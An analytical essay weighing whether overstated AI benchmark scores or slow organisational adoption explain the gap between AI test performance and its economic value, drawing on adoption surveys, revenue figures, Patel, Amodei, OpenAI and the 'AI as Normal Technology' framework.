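# Whether overstated test scores and slow adoption are separable explanations of AI's usefulness gap

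## The usefulness gap and its two usual explanations

The usefulness gap is the difference between what AI test scores lead people to expect and the value that AI delivers in ordinary work. The two usual explanations are that the tests overstate what AI systems can do, and that the ability is real but firms and workers need time to put it to use. People who argue about AI tend to pick one and treat it as the rival of the other. It is not obvious that the two can be separated, either conceptually or in the data, as this assumes.

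### Scores, use and profit

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level is Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong systems.

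Use in firms has grown much more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. At the end of July 2026, 22% of them used AI, four percentage points more than at the start of the year, according to Tran's (2026) *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share reached 24.6% in early October and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1.

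Profits have moved even less. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, eight in ten respondents reported that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% credited it with any part of their company's operating profit. NDTV's *AI Making Workers More Productive, Not Companies, Claims McKinsey Top Executive* described that share as flat on the year before. Silicon Canals, a news site, gave about 39% for the 2025 edition and added that most of those respondents put the effect below 5%. The two-point fall may be noise, but the share did not rise over roughly the period in which FrontierMath's hardest tier went from almost entirely unsolved to almost entirely solved.

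Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an October 2026 revision covered almost 9,000 executives in seven countries and found 78% of firms using AI, with annual productivity growth up by only 0.2%. These later figures are second-hand, and the newspaper article also promotes a training course.

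### What counts as adoption

Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. The gap between 25% of firms and 78% probably has a lot to do with what, and whom, each survey counts. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and it then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) showed that among the largest firms, those with 250 or more employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 under the broader wording, and about 40% by October. Results from before and after the change are not comparable, so the jump between them is not evidence of a rush to buy AI.

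The wording changed again in October 2026 because an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK, in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, cautioned that no one has established that the new name caused the confusion.

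Estimates of AI adoption depend on the counting method. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt more. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reported that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used corporate spending data recorded by the company Ramp and found that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That count excludes free tools and AI features inside other software, and it does not measure how heavily firms use what they buy.

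The last omission matters most for the usefulness gap. If three quarters of firms have AI and nine tenths of executives see no effect, firms' failure to buy AI cannot fully explain the gap. But many firms that have it have barely begun to use it. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Tran reports that in a Census survey of February 2026, about half of the businesses that used AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. Most of these surveys count a firm with a chatbot subscription and no settled purpose for it as an adopter, though its work has hardly changed.

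### When the tests are wrong

In this debate, measurement error means a benchmark score that overstates or understates how well a system does real work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example from medicine. The health-records company Epic supplied hospitals with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases. It is an older kind of prediction tool, not a chatbot, and the test that overstated its performance was not a public benchmark, but the same reasoning applies. Hospitals had already adopted the model widely, so slow adoption cannot explain why it was less useful than expected.

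Test scores overstate how useful a model is at real work for several reasons. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Benchmark tasks are also simpler and more self-contained than real jobs. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a review of research on AI and productivity, describes ordinary work as chains of subtasks with follow-up questions, waiting times and approvals in between, so a model may excel at one subtask while the bottleneck is elsewhere. Automated checks can also miss poor quality, because they pass a program if it produces the right outputs. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a finding that nearly 40% of the solutions from one set of code-writing systems contained security vulnerabilities. They add that a test taken at one sitting doesn't measure whether users keep their own skills over time, and that a good average can hide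 a group of people for whom the system fails badly.

Their evidence is a collection of 25 or 28 cases (their count varies), each chosen because something went wrong. The cases are good evidence that scores mislead in these ways, but they don't show how often this happens.

An accurate score can also mislead a buyer, because it measures whether a system can do a task, while the buyer needs to know its reliability, meaning how consistently it gets a given kind of real task right. A common score for code, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any one of k attempts passes. With k set at ten, a system can earn full credit for a problem that it gets wrong nine times out of ten. The Decoder reports that on ResearchGym, a test built on whole research projects, the best agent improved on existing results in one run out of fifteen. Newer models may well do better. The one success shows that the agent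 is capable of such an improvement, but a manager would still have to catch the fourteen failures, which may be reason enough not to adopt it.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. A faulty answer key marks correct work as wrong, and audits have found such keys in benchmarks. A test that gives a model one attempt and no tools may miss what the model can do with tools. So to show that AI is worse than its scores suggest, a critic has to show that a benchmark's flaws inflate the scores, not just that the benchmark is badly made.

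### When the work has not caught up

Diffusion lag is the time between when a system can do useful work and when people widely use it for that work. The Decoder summarises a randomised trial that gives an idea of this lag inside firms. Researchers followed 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months. In the second half of the trial, workers who actively used the AI tool spent about two hours less a week on email and worked less after hours. But the researchers found no clear sign that the saved time went into other tasks or that overall work patterns had changed.

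Someone who favours the lag explanation will say that the tool worked, but the companies had kept the same meetings, approvals and division of jobs. On this view, they would reorganise around the tool in time, but six months is too short to find out. A sceptic can reply that saving two hours on email is all the tool can do, however long the companies wait. The trial rules out the view that AI does nothing for office workers, but it does not decide between these two explanations. A longer trial would help only if the companies actually tried to reorganise.

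### Four explanations from 2017

The puzzle predates chatbots. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line Fortune has since applied to AI. Thirty years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked why productivity growth was weak despite impressive advances in machine learning, and offered four possible answers.

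The simplest explanation is false hopes, meaning that the technology will not do what its admirers expect. A second is mismeasured output, where the benefits exist but economic statistics don't record them. A third is concentrated gains, where a few firms capture the benefits and others waste effort fighting over them, leaving little for the economy as a whole. The fourth is implementation lags, the years firms need to develop and install what else a new technology depends on. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which 24 Chasa retells from the economist Paul David. Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the factory's layout, and productivity jumped only when they redesigned it, about four decades after electricity arrived. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson thought a case could be made for all four explanations and judged lags most likely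 to be the main cause.

Diffusion lag fits easily under implementation lags. Measurement error belongs under false hopes, since inflated scores can create them. People can also form false hopes from an accurate score, by assuming that a system that solves research mathematics must be able to run a payroll.

Mismeasured output is a problem with economic statistics, and is distinct from measurement error in AI benchmarks. National output includes little of the benefit people get from free online services, and that would be true even if every AI benchmark were flawless. Both problems make the usefulness gap look wider than it is, because bad benchmarks inflate what people expect of AI and bad statistics understate what it delivers. Individual companies can mismeasure output too. The Decoder cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives used counts of activity, such as emails sent, to judge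 productivity. An executive at such a company who reports no effect from AI may have had no way to notice one, which is some reason to treat the "nine in ten" figure with caution.

The two usual explanations are not the only possible ones, so refuting one does not prove the other. Gains may also be concentrated in a few areas. Eric Kutcher, the chair of McKinsey North America, said in October 2026 that companies had not seen enterprise-wide productivity gains "with the exception of a few areas", and NDTV identified software development as the exception. Such gains could be large where they occur and still leave most firms with none to report.

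### Three senses of "separable"

Someone who calls measurement error and diffusion lag separable may only mean that they are different concepts, which is true, since each can exist without the other. If a benchmark were flawless but firms took twenty years to act on it, the whole gap would be lag. If a benchmark's answers had leaked but firms put the system to full use the next morning, the whole gap would be error.

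A stronger claim is that overstated test scores and slow adoption are independent causes of the gap. This means that changing one does not change the other, and that each affects the gap by the same amount regardless of the other.

A separate claim is that data can divide the gap into shares, with a certain percentage due to faulty tests and the rest to slow uptake. This may not be possible even if the two causes are independent. If two people fill a tank from separate hoses without meters, each adds a definite number of litres, but you can't work out how much each added from the water level alone.

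The length and width of a rectangle show how two things can differ in concept and still fail the other two tests. Suppose a builder planned a terrace of 10 by 10 metres but laid one of 6 by 5, which is 70 square metres too small. Correcting only the length gives 10 by 5 and recovers 20 square metres. Correcting only the width gives 6 by 10 and recovers 30. Together these account for 50 of the missing 70. The builder recovers the other 20 only by correcting both sides, so that area belongs to neither side alone. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. The builder can split it in half or assign all of it to the length, but measuring the terrace gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

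The value of AI at work plausibly behaves like the area of the terrace, with ability and use multiplying like length and width. A brilliant system that nobody uses delivers nothing, and neither does a system that everybody uses but that cannot do the work. The planned length represents the ability that a test score implies, and the length as built represents the ability the system has. The planned width represents full use, and the width as built represents present use. Some of the missing value then depends on both shortfalls at once, so any attempt to calculate shares needs a rule for dividing that part.

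The terrace analogy is also too simple, because a builder can lengthen a terrace without changing its width, whereas ability and use may affect each other. Firms may hold back from AI because it is unreliable, in which case the shortfall in ability causes part of the shortfall in use. What a firm builds around a model may also change how well the model does the job.

The two explanations can even cover the same shortfall. Mondal and Bhardwaj define an AI system's utility as the change it makes in what a particular user can do, given a particular goal and setting. By this definition, a capable system will have low utility in an office where nobody has had any training. They would treat the gap between that low utility and the system's benchmark score as a failure of evaluation, while an economist could attribute it to slow adoption.

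## Missing ability or slow adoption: the case for each alone

Some accounts of the usefulness gap, including "AI as normal technology", draw on both explanations. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks missing ability is enough to explain the gap. He calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", a consoling story people tell to avoid admitting that the models lack the abilities most valuable work requires.

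### Hiring people and hiring models

Patel notes that firms hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky. Employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, a bad hire is expensive, and a new employee may need months to become useful. An AI system with the abilities of a good office worker would avoid most of these problems. It could read a company's message history and shared files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies of itself had learned there. Once one copy had proved itself, the firm could run as many more as it liked. AI labour should therefore spread through firms faster than human labour does. Yet firms spend trillions on human labour and comparatively little on AI. Patel concludes that today's models can't do what human workers do.

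Patel takes a version of the comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do it too, whatever the answer is. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, uses "AGI" for a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and he says that it does not exist yet. He is predicting how a future machine would behave. Patel uses the same prediction to argue that AGI does not exist yet, because it would spread immediately and no current AI is doing so.

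Patel's logic is fine, but it shows only that the models fall short of a complete human worker, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. A system can fall well short of that and still be capable of far more than firms use it for.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses that human workers are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a few remarks and some practice. It wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task specific to that lab.

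Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on experts to write questions and sample answers for the skills being tested. If Millidge is right, test scores can mislead even when no answers have leaked. A model trained this way may have learned the tested skill. But an employer can usually infer from a person's good exam result that she will learn the next thing quickly too, and that inference may fail for a model.

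The comparison with hiring also has a weakness, because firms have always been organised around people. Managers know how to brief and correct a person. The law establishes who is liable for an employee's mistakes, and schools and previous employers vouch for applicants. AI does not yet have settled equivalents for much of this, and developing them would take time however capable the models were. Skilled immigrants don't always join an economy immediately either. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence for reasons unrelated to her skill.

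### What the revenue shows

Patel also infers missing ability from AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models could do their work, he reasons, customers would pay AI companies trillions. He put the companies' actual revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that.

That was too large a factor even in December 2025. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), and Anthropic's chief executive put his company's at $9–10 billion. If knowledge workers earn about $30 trillion, the two companies' combined revenue of about $30 billion was a thousandth of that.

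The ratio has since shrunk, though the latest figures come from unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), relied on a single source for Anthropic's run rate at the end of July. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), also cited unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions about the figure. Less than seven weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, so the two reports may not count the same thing. If the Reuters and Axios figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue is running at about $135 billion a year, or 1/220 of the wage bill. These are annualised rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year.

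Revenue more than quadrupled, which Patel can attribute to better models and defenders of the slow-adoption explanation can attribute to customers finally buying. Patel forecast that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. The reported figures suggest they are well on the way to that revenue, with four years left.

Wages are also a flawed yardstick for AI revenue. In the same essay, Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would push prices down towards costs. Suppose a model could do a $100,000 job for $1,000 worth of tokens. If models did all the world's knowledge work at that price, the companies would collect 1% of the wage bill, or $300 billion. That is only about twice what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earn now, though their models plainly do far less than half of all knowledge work. These prices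 are invented, but without real ones nobody can infer the models' ability from revenue.

### Amodei's two curves

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put his case to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models. Amodei said he does not believe AI is "basically at AGI", and that if a data centre contained the equivalent of a country of geniuses, everyone in Washington would know. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. They therefore agree that the models lack some abilities and that adoption lags, but disagree about how large the adoption lag is.

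Amodei describes two fast exponential curves, one for the models' ability and one, downstream of it, for their spread through the economy. He expects that spread to be faster than for any previous technology, but not instant. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is easy for a developer to set up, but individual developers and young startups adopt it many months before a large food-sales company does. At the large company, legal, security and compliance staff have to review and approve it, and somebody has to arrange access for everyone. Executives far removed from the AI world have to convince themselves that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to people two levels down how 3,000 developers are going to start using it.

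Amodei's comparison is better evidence than a general claim that companies are slow, because the startup and the food company can buy the same model. If one starts using it in March and the other in November, a general defect in the model can't explain the difference. A sceptic could reply that the tool works less well on the food company's older, messier code, and Amodei gives no figures that rule this out. The delay he describes is also fairly short. A lag of many months would leave the food company roughly where the startups were last year, and the startups may not have closed the usefulness gap either.

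Amodei appears to run Anthropic on the assumption that adoption lags behind ability. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing power before it knows how much customers will buy. Amodei thinks that systems as able as a country of geniuses could arrive within one or two years, but that trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or at a stretch five. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So he orders less than his forecast of ability alone would justify. He would also order less if he doubted that forecast, so his caution is weak evidence for a lag in particular.

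He expected Anthropic's revenue growth, about tenfold a year since 2023, to slow somewhat in 2026. If Reuters's source is right, it sped up.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI also holds that use trails ability, and calls the difference a capability overhang, which it has defined in two ways. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), an OpenAI report from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. The second definition leaves out value, so someone who used AI more intensively and got nothing from it would still count as reducing the overhang.

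OpenAI measured it by comparing customers on the same paid plan, ChatGPT Plus. It used the number of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem, as a sign of how demanding each person's requests were. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical Plus customer. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

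These figures describe differences between users, and most products have both casual and devoted customers. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it does not accurately measure the most the tools can do. Someone who seldom asks ChatGPT a hard question may have an easy job, or may have stopped after getting a bad answer. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits those features would both use them more and save more time.

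OpenAI's evidence that unused ability exists comes from benchmarks. It cites GDPval, its own test of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations, and says leading models matched industry experts on about 70% of them. If that score overstates what the models do in ordinary work, the overhang is smaller by the same amount. Measuring the overhang from a benchmark assumes that the benchmark has no measurement error, and so counts the whole usefulness gap as overhang.

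Several commentators have pointed out that the idea suits a company that sells subscriptions. Benedict Evans, an analyst quoted by Willison, thinks such talk is a way to avoid saying that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit (a product the market plainly wants). heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* calls the warning advertising and objects that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. OpenAI's motive doesn't make the claim false, but its own staff sometimes describe the gap in ways that fit the missing-ability explanation. According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that workers use AI badly, giving it tasks that are either too small, such as searches, or too big. The tasks that are too big are evidence of missing ability, because the model can't do them.

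Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work at the Wharton School, blames organisations more than individual users. Microsoft's summary of his article for The Economist says he argues that firms keep AI from doing its best work by putting it through cautious approval procedures and fitting it into existing structures. Microsoft, another vendor, adds that the model lacks information that staff have, so for every task someone has to explain where the data is, how to format the result and which standards apply. It recommends that firms write down how they do each kind of work as reusable instructions, which it calls skills.

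The model needs written instructions because it does not retain what somebody told it yesterday, which is what Patel complains about. A new employee knows where the data is by her second week, even if nobody has written it down. The problem therefore seems to be a missing ability rather than lag, even though the firm has writing to do and hasn't done it.

### Factories and the productivity J-curve

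Economists who attribute the gap to slow adoption can explain why a good technology might produce little at first. In Paul David's history of electrification, the big gains came only after owners redesigned their factories. In the old factories, a single engine turned a long shaft, belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, and the layout had to suit the shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Making these changes often required a new factory, and owners whose old factories were still sound had good reason to delay. They also needed engineers and architects who knew how to design the new kind, and few did until other owners had built some.

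Electrification is only partly a case of slow adoption, though, because electricity also became much cheaper over those decades. The technology factories finally adopted was therefore better value than the one they had been slow to adopt.

After publishing their four explanations in 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson worked out how this kind of rebuilding affects productivity statistics. They called the result the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year, it takes ten of them off production to organise its data, write new procedures and train the others. The remaining 90 make 90 units. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so they record a 10% fall in productivity, although nobody has become worse at their job. The ten have produced a valuable new way of working, but the firm doesn't sell it and the statistics don't count it as output.

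Two years later all 100 workers are back in production, and the new procedures help them make 120 units. Statisticians now record productivity 20% above its starting level. This overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is the return on ten worker-years of labour that the firm invested earlier. If those ten workers had built a machine, statisticians would have counted it as output when they built it and as an input when the firm used it. They do neither with unmeasured investment like these procedures, so they first understate productivity growth and later overstate it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J shape.

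The J-curve could explain why AI helps in particular workplaces while national figures barely move. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that customer-support agents using an AI tool resolved about 3.2 problems an hour by the tenth month, compared with about 2.6 for agents who never had it. It adds that such effects may take longer to appear in aggregate statistics.

But the dip happens only in firms that are investing. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions and changes nothing else has not taken ten workers off production, so it has no hidden investment that could explain its flat figures or pay off later. The dip also looks the same when the investment fails. If the ten workers had spent their year on a system that never worked, statisticians would still have recorded 90 units from 100 workers. Microsoft says productivity has always recovered from the dip in a J-curve, but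 that may be because people use the term only when productivity recovers.

Patel could also answer that a motor is a poor analogy for AI, because a motor can't reorganise a factory. A sufficiently able AI might do much of the reorganising itself, in which case the delay should be short. Amodei partly agrees. In one of his examples, a company may have to rewrite an old program that checks software before release in order to make full use of a model. The model can do the rewriting, he says, but somebody has to tell it to, and that takes time.

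### Same job, different habits

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports who uses generative AI and for what. The data come from an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 people in each round, weighted to match the government's labour survey. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers asked workers their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks, taken from a government database. Workers ticked the tasks they did, and then the ones that AI regularly helped them with.

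By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Researchers call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but in most occupations fewer than half did. Rates ranged from about 5% among animal caretakers to 87% among computer and information research scientists. No task had a rate above 70%.

Workers with the same tasks also differ widely in how much they use AI. The task itself explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Accounting for differences between individual workers as well raises the figure to 44%, and age, sex, race and education explain little of that rise.

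Bick and colleagues suspect that learning is part of the reason. People who had used AI for six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. Enthusiasts may simply have started earlier, so the researchers tried to remove the effect of enthusiasm. They predicted each person's AI use from how often other people used AI for the same tasks. Within broad occupational groups, a rise of ten percentage points in a worker's use of AI on other tasks went with a rise of about five points in their use of it on a given task. The estimate is sound only if enthusiasts are no more likely than others in their group to move towards tasks that suit AI, and they may well be.

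Someone who blames slow adoption can argue that if two analysts have access to the same models and do the same task, but only one uses AI, the difference between them can't come from the models. They can add that if people use AI for more of their work as they learn, current use is well below its eventual level.

Someone on Patel's side can reply that the same listed task may be routine for one worker and full of exceptions for another, and that a non-user may have tried AI and found it inadequate. Among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use stayed flat from late 2024 to May 2026, even though the models improved a great deal. The flat average isn't decisive, because a steady arrival of light users would hold it down even if everyone else was using AI more.

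The simple model that Bick and colleagues set out shows why survey data like theirs can't settle the matter. The overall productivity gain from AI is

gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

where, for each task t, ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much AI raises their productivity when they do. A worker adopts AI for a task only if gₜ exceeds that worker's own cost of adopting it, which includes learning, company rules and reluctance. So aₜ depends on gₜ. When few people use AI for a task, the costs may be high, which is lag, or the gain may be small, which is missing ability.

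Bick and colleagues predicted adoption from earlier ratings of how much language models could speed up each task. These ratings are forecasts of ability, not benchmark scores, but they serve a similar purpose here. They implied that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 7.6% did. The researchers suggest that clerical workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to adopt AI, and that confidentiality rules and standardised procedures may limit adoption. They also acknowledge that the ratings can be wrong about how much AI helps. A wrong rating would be similar to measurement error, and the shortfall of 46 percentage points would look the same whether it came from wrong ratings or slow adoption.

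### Where each case gives way

Patel can explain almost any obstacle as a missing ability. If lawyers hold up a purchase, he can say that a better model would have satisfied them. If staff don't know how to write instructions for a model, he can say that a better one would have understood them anyway. Taken far enough, this rules out slow adoption by definition, because a more capable model would overcome whatever keeps the current one out of use. Amodei points out that it took about a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and nobody would attribute that delay to an ability the vaccine lacked.

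To avoid this, Patel has to name a particular ability and show that its absence causes failures that more time and better organisation would not fix. He comes fairly close with learning on the job. He told Amodei that he had tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast, including one to pick the best clips from a transcript. The models might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he had no lasting way to help them improve as he would with an employee, so he still hired people. This is one man's experience with models that are now out of date, but slow adoption doesn't explain it, because the task involves only text, his business is small, and he wanted the tools to work.

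Anthropic is an awkward case for Amodei, because if slow adoption explained most of the gap, the gap should be small at a company that builds the models and uses them eagerly. Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code there, and that some engineers wrote none. Yet he estimated that coding models sped up work by perhaps 15–20% in total, up from about 5% six months before. He explained the difference with Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the other parts. He said Anthropic was working to remove the remaining bottlenecks. Reorganisation may remove some of them, while others may require better models, and his estimate doesn't show how many there are of each kind.

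Amodei also weakens the separation between his two curves somewhat. When Patel asked when AI could do the work of his video editors, Amodei said it would first need to be very good at operating a computer, which he called one of the things "actually blocking deployment". Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he said computer use still had to reach a certain level of reliability. If a firm waits for that level because the tool does not yet work for its purposes, the delay is not slow adoption. Patel suspects that coding moved ahead of other work partly because a codebase serves as a memory for the model.

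Even the speed of legal review and budget approval seems to depend on how good the product is. Amodei said that many large companies were cutting short their usual purchasing procedures for Claude Code because they found it so productive. They were moving much faster than when Anthropic offered them only its ordinary API, which lets a company's own software use the models. So the delay on his second curve depends partly on the first.

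## AI as normal technology, an account that uses both

Patel blames the usefulness gap on missing ability, and Amodei blames a good part of it on slow adoption. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan use both explanations in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to change the economy the way those did, over decades, because people first have to turn technical advances into products and then rearrange their work around the products. They expect the change to take that long even if the models keep improving fast.

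### Four stages and their speed limits

Kapoor and Narayanan separate invention, which is developing new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which is building products that people can use. Diffusion follows in two stages. In early adoption, individuals and firms start using the products and learn what to do with them. In adaptation, organisations, laws and norms change to suit the products. In his slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a measure and some "speed limits", or things that slow it down.

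| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding; the last-mile problem |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capability versus reliability; diffusion |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

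The slides list the eight speed limits in order, apparently two for each stage. Herding is the tendency of researchers to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The last-mile problem is the effort it takes to get from nearly working to working. Diffusion can limit products even though it comes after them, because developers often find out what is wrong with a product only when people use it.

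The measures matter most for the usefulness gap. An uplift study gives professionals an AI tool for realistic work and checks how much it helps them. A benchmark measures only the first stage, so anyone who treats a benchmark score as a forecast of economic growth is assuming that nothing goes wrong in the other two.

### The bar exam and construct validity

Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the multiple-choice and written parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, scoring in the 90th percentile. Many American states use the exam to license lawyers. Kapoor and Narayanan think the result is very weak evidence that AI can practise law. As Narayanan puts it, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam gives a lot of weight to knowledge of the subject, which language models retrieve well, and less to practical skills that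 are hard to test in a standard format.

This is an objection to the test's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Martinez (2024) objected instead to the score, pointing out that the exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, that states almost always report only pass rates, and that OpenAI's technical report gave no direct citation for how the 90th percentile was calculated. If OpenAI had resolved all these doubts and the score were accurate, the exam would still have been a poor guide to legal work.

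Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that tests are worst for the work where they would matter most. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because good lawyers can disagree about strategy, yet automating it would change the profession far more. They see the same pattern in programming, where self-contained problems are easy to score but much of a software engineer's job is not. Two professions are weak evidence for a general rule, and newer tests such as GDPval use longer pieces of professional work. But the rule is plausible, because test writers must leave out whatever they can't score.

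The remedy in "AI as Normal Technology" is to build the product and try it with professionals. When the essay was written, such studies generally found that AI helped modestly, more as an aid than as a replacement. The essay names copywriters and translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

An uplift study can't isolate the model's ability, though, because it measures the model inside a particular product, used by people who may have had it for a week. A lawyer will probably get more from the same tool in her second year of using it, so a disappointing result may partly reflect her inexperience. Replacing the benchmark with an uplift study therefore reduces measurement error, but the result then includes some effect of diffusion lag.

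### Slow adoption, and good reasons not to adopt

Kapoor and Narayanan begin their account of the lag with decisions that can do serious harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that diffusion in such areas lags decades behind innovation, mainly because nobody can anticipate all the ways a complex model might fail.

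This may not be a lag. If a newer method predicts people's behaviour no better than regression does, an agency that sticks with regression isn't behind. According to a post on organ transplants in Kapoor and Narayanan's own newsletter, simple formulas sometimes provide most of the benefits of predictive AI without the downsides. To call this a lag, they would need to show that the agencies would benefit from switching.

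"AI as Normal Technology" gives Epic's sepsis model as one example of why caution is reasonable. The model did well in validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it was using a decision that came after the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. This was an error in the test, but Kapoor and Narayanan rightly use it to explain slow adoption, since a hospital that has seen a model test well and then perform badly has a reason to wait next time.

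For less dangerous work, "AI as Normal Technology" attributes slow adoption to the time people need to change their habits. It cites researchers who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, with a gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is exactly a quarter of the share of hours. The researchers therefore seem to have multiplied that share by an assumed 25% gain in productivity per hour of use, in which case the figure isn't independent evidence of how much AI helps.

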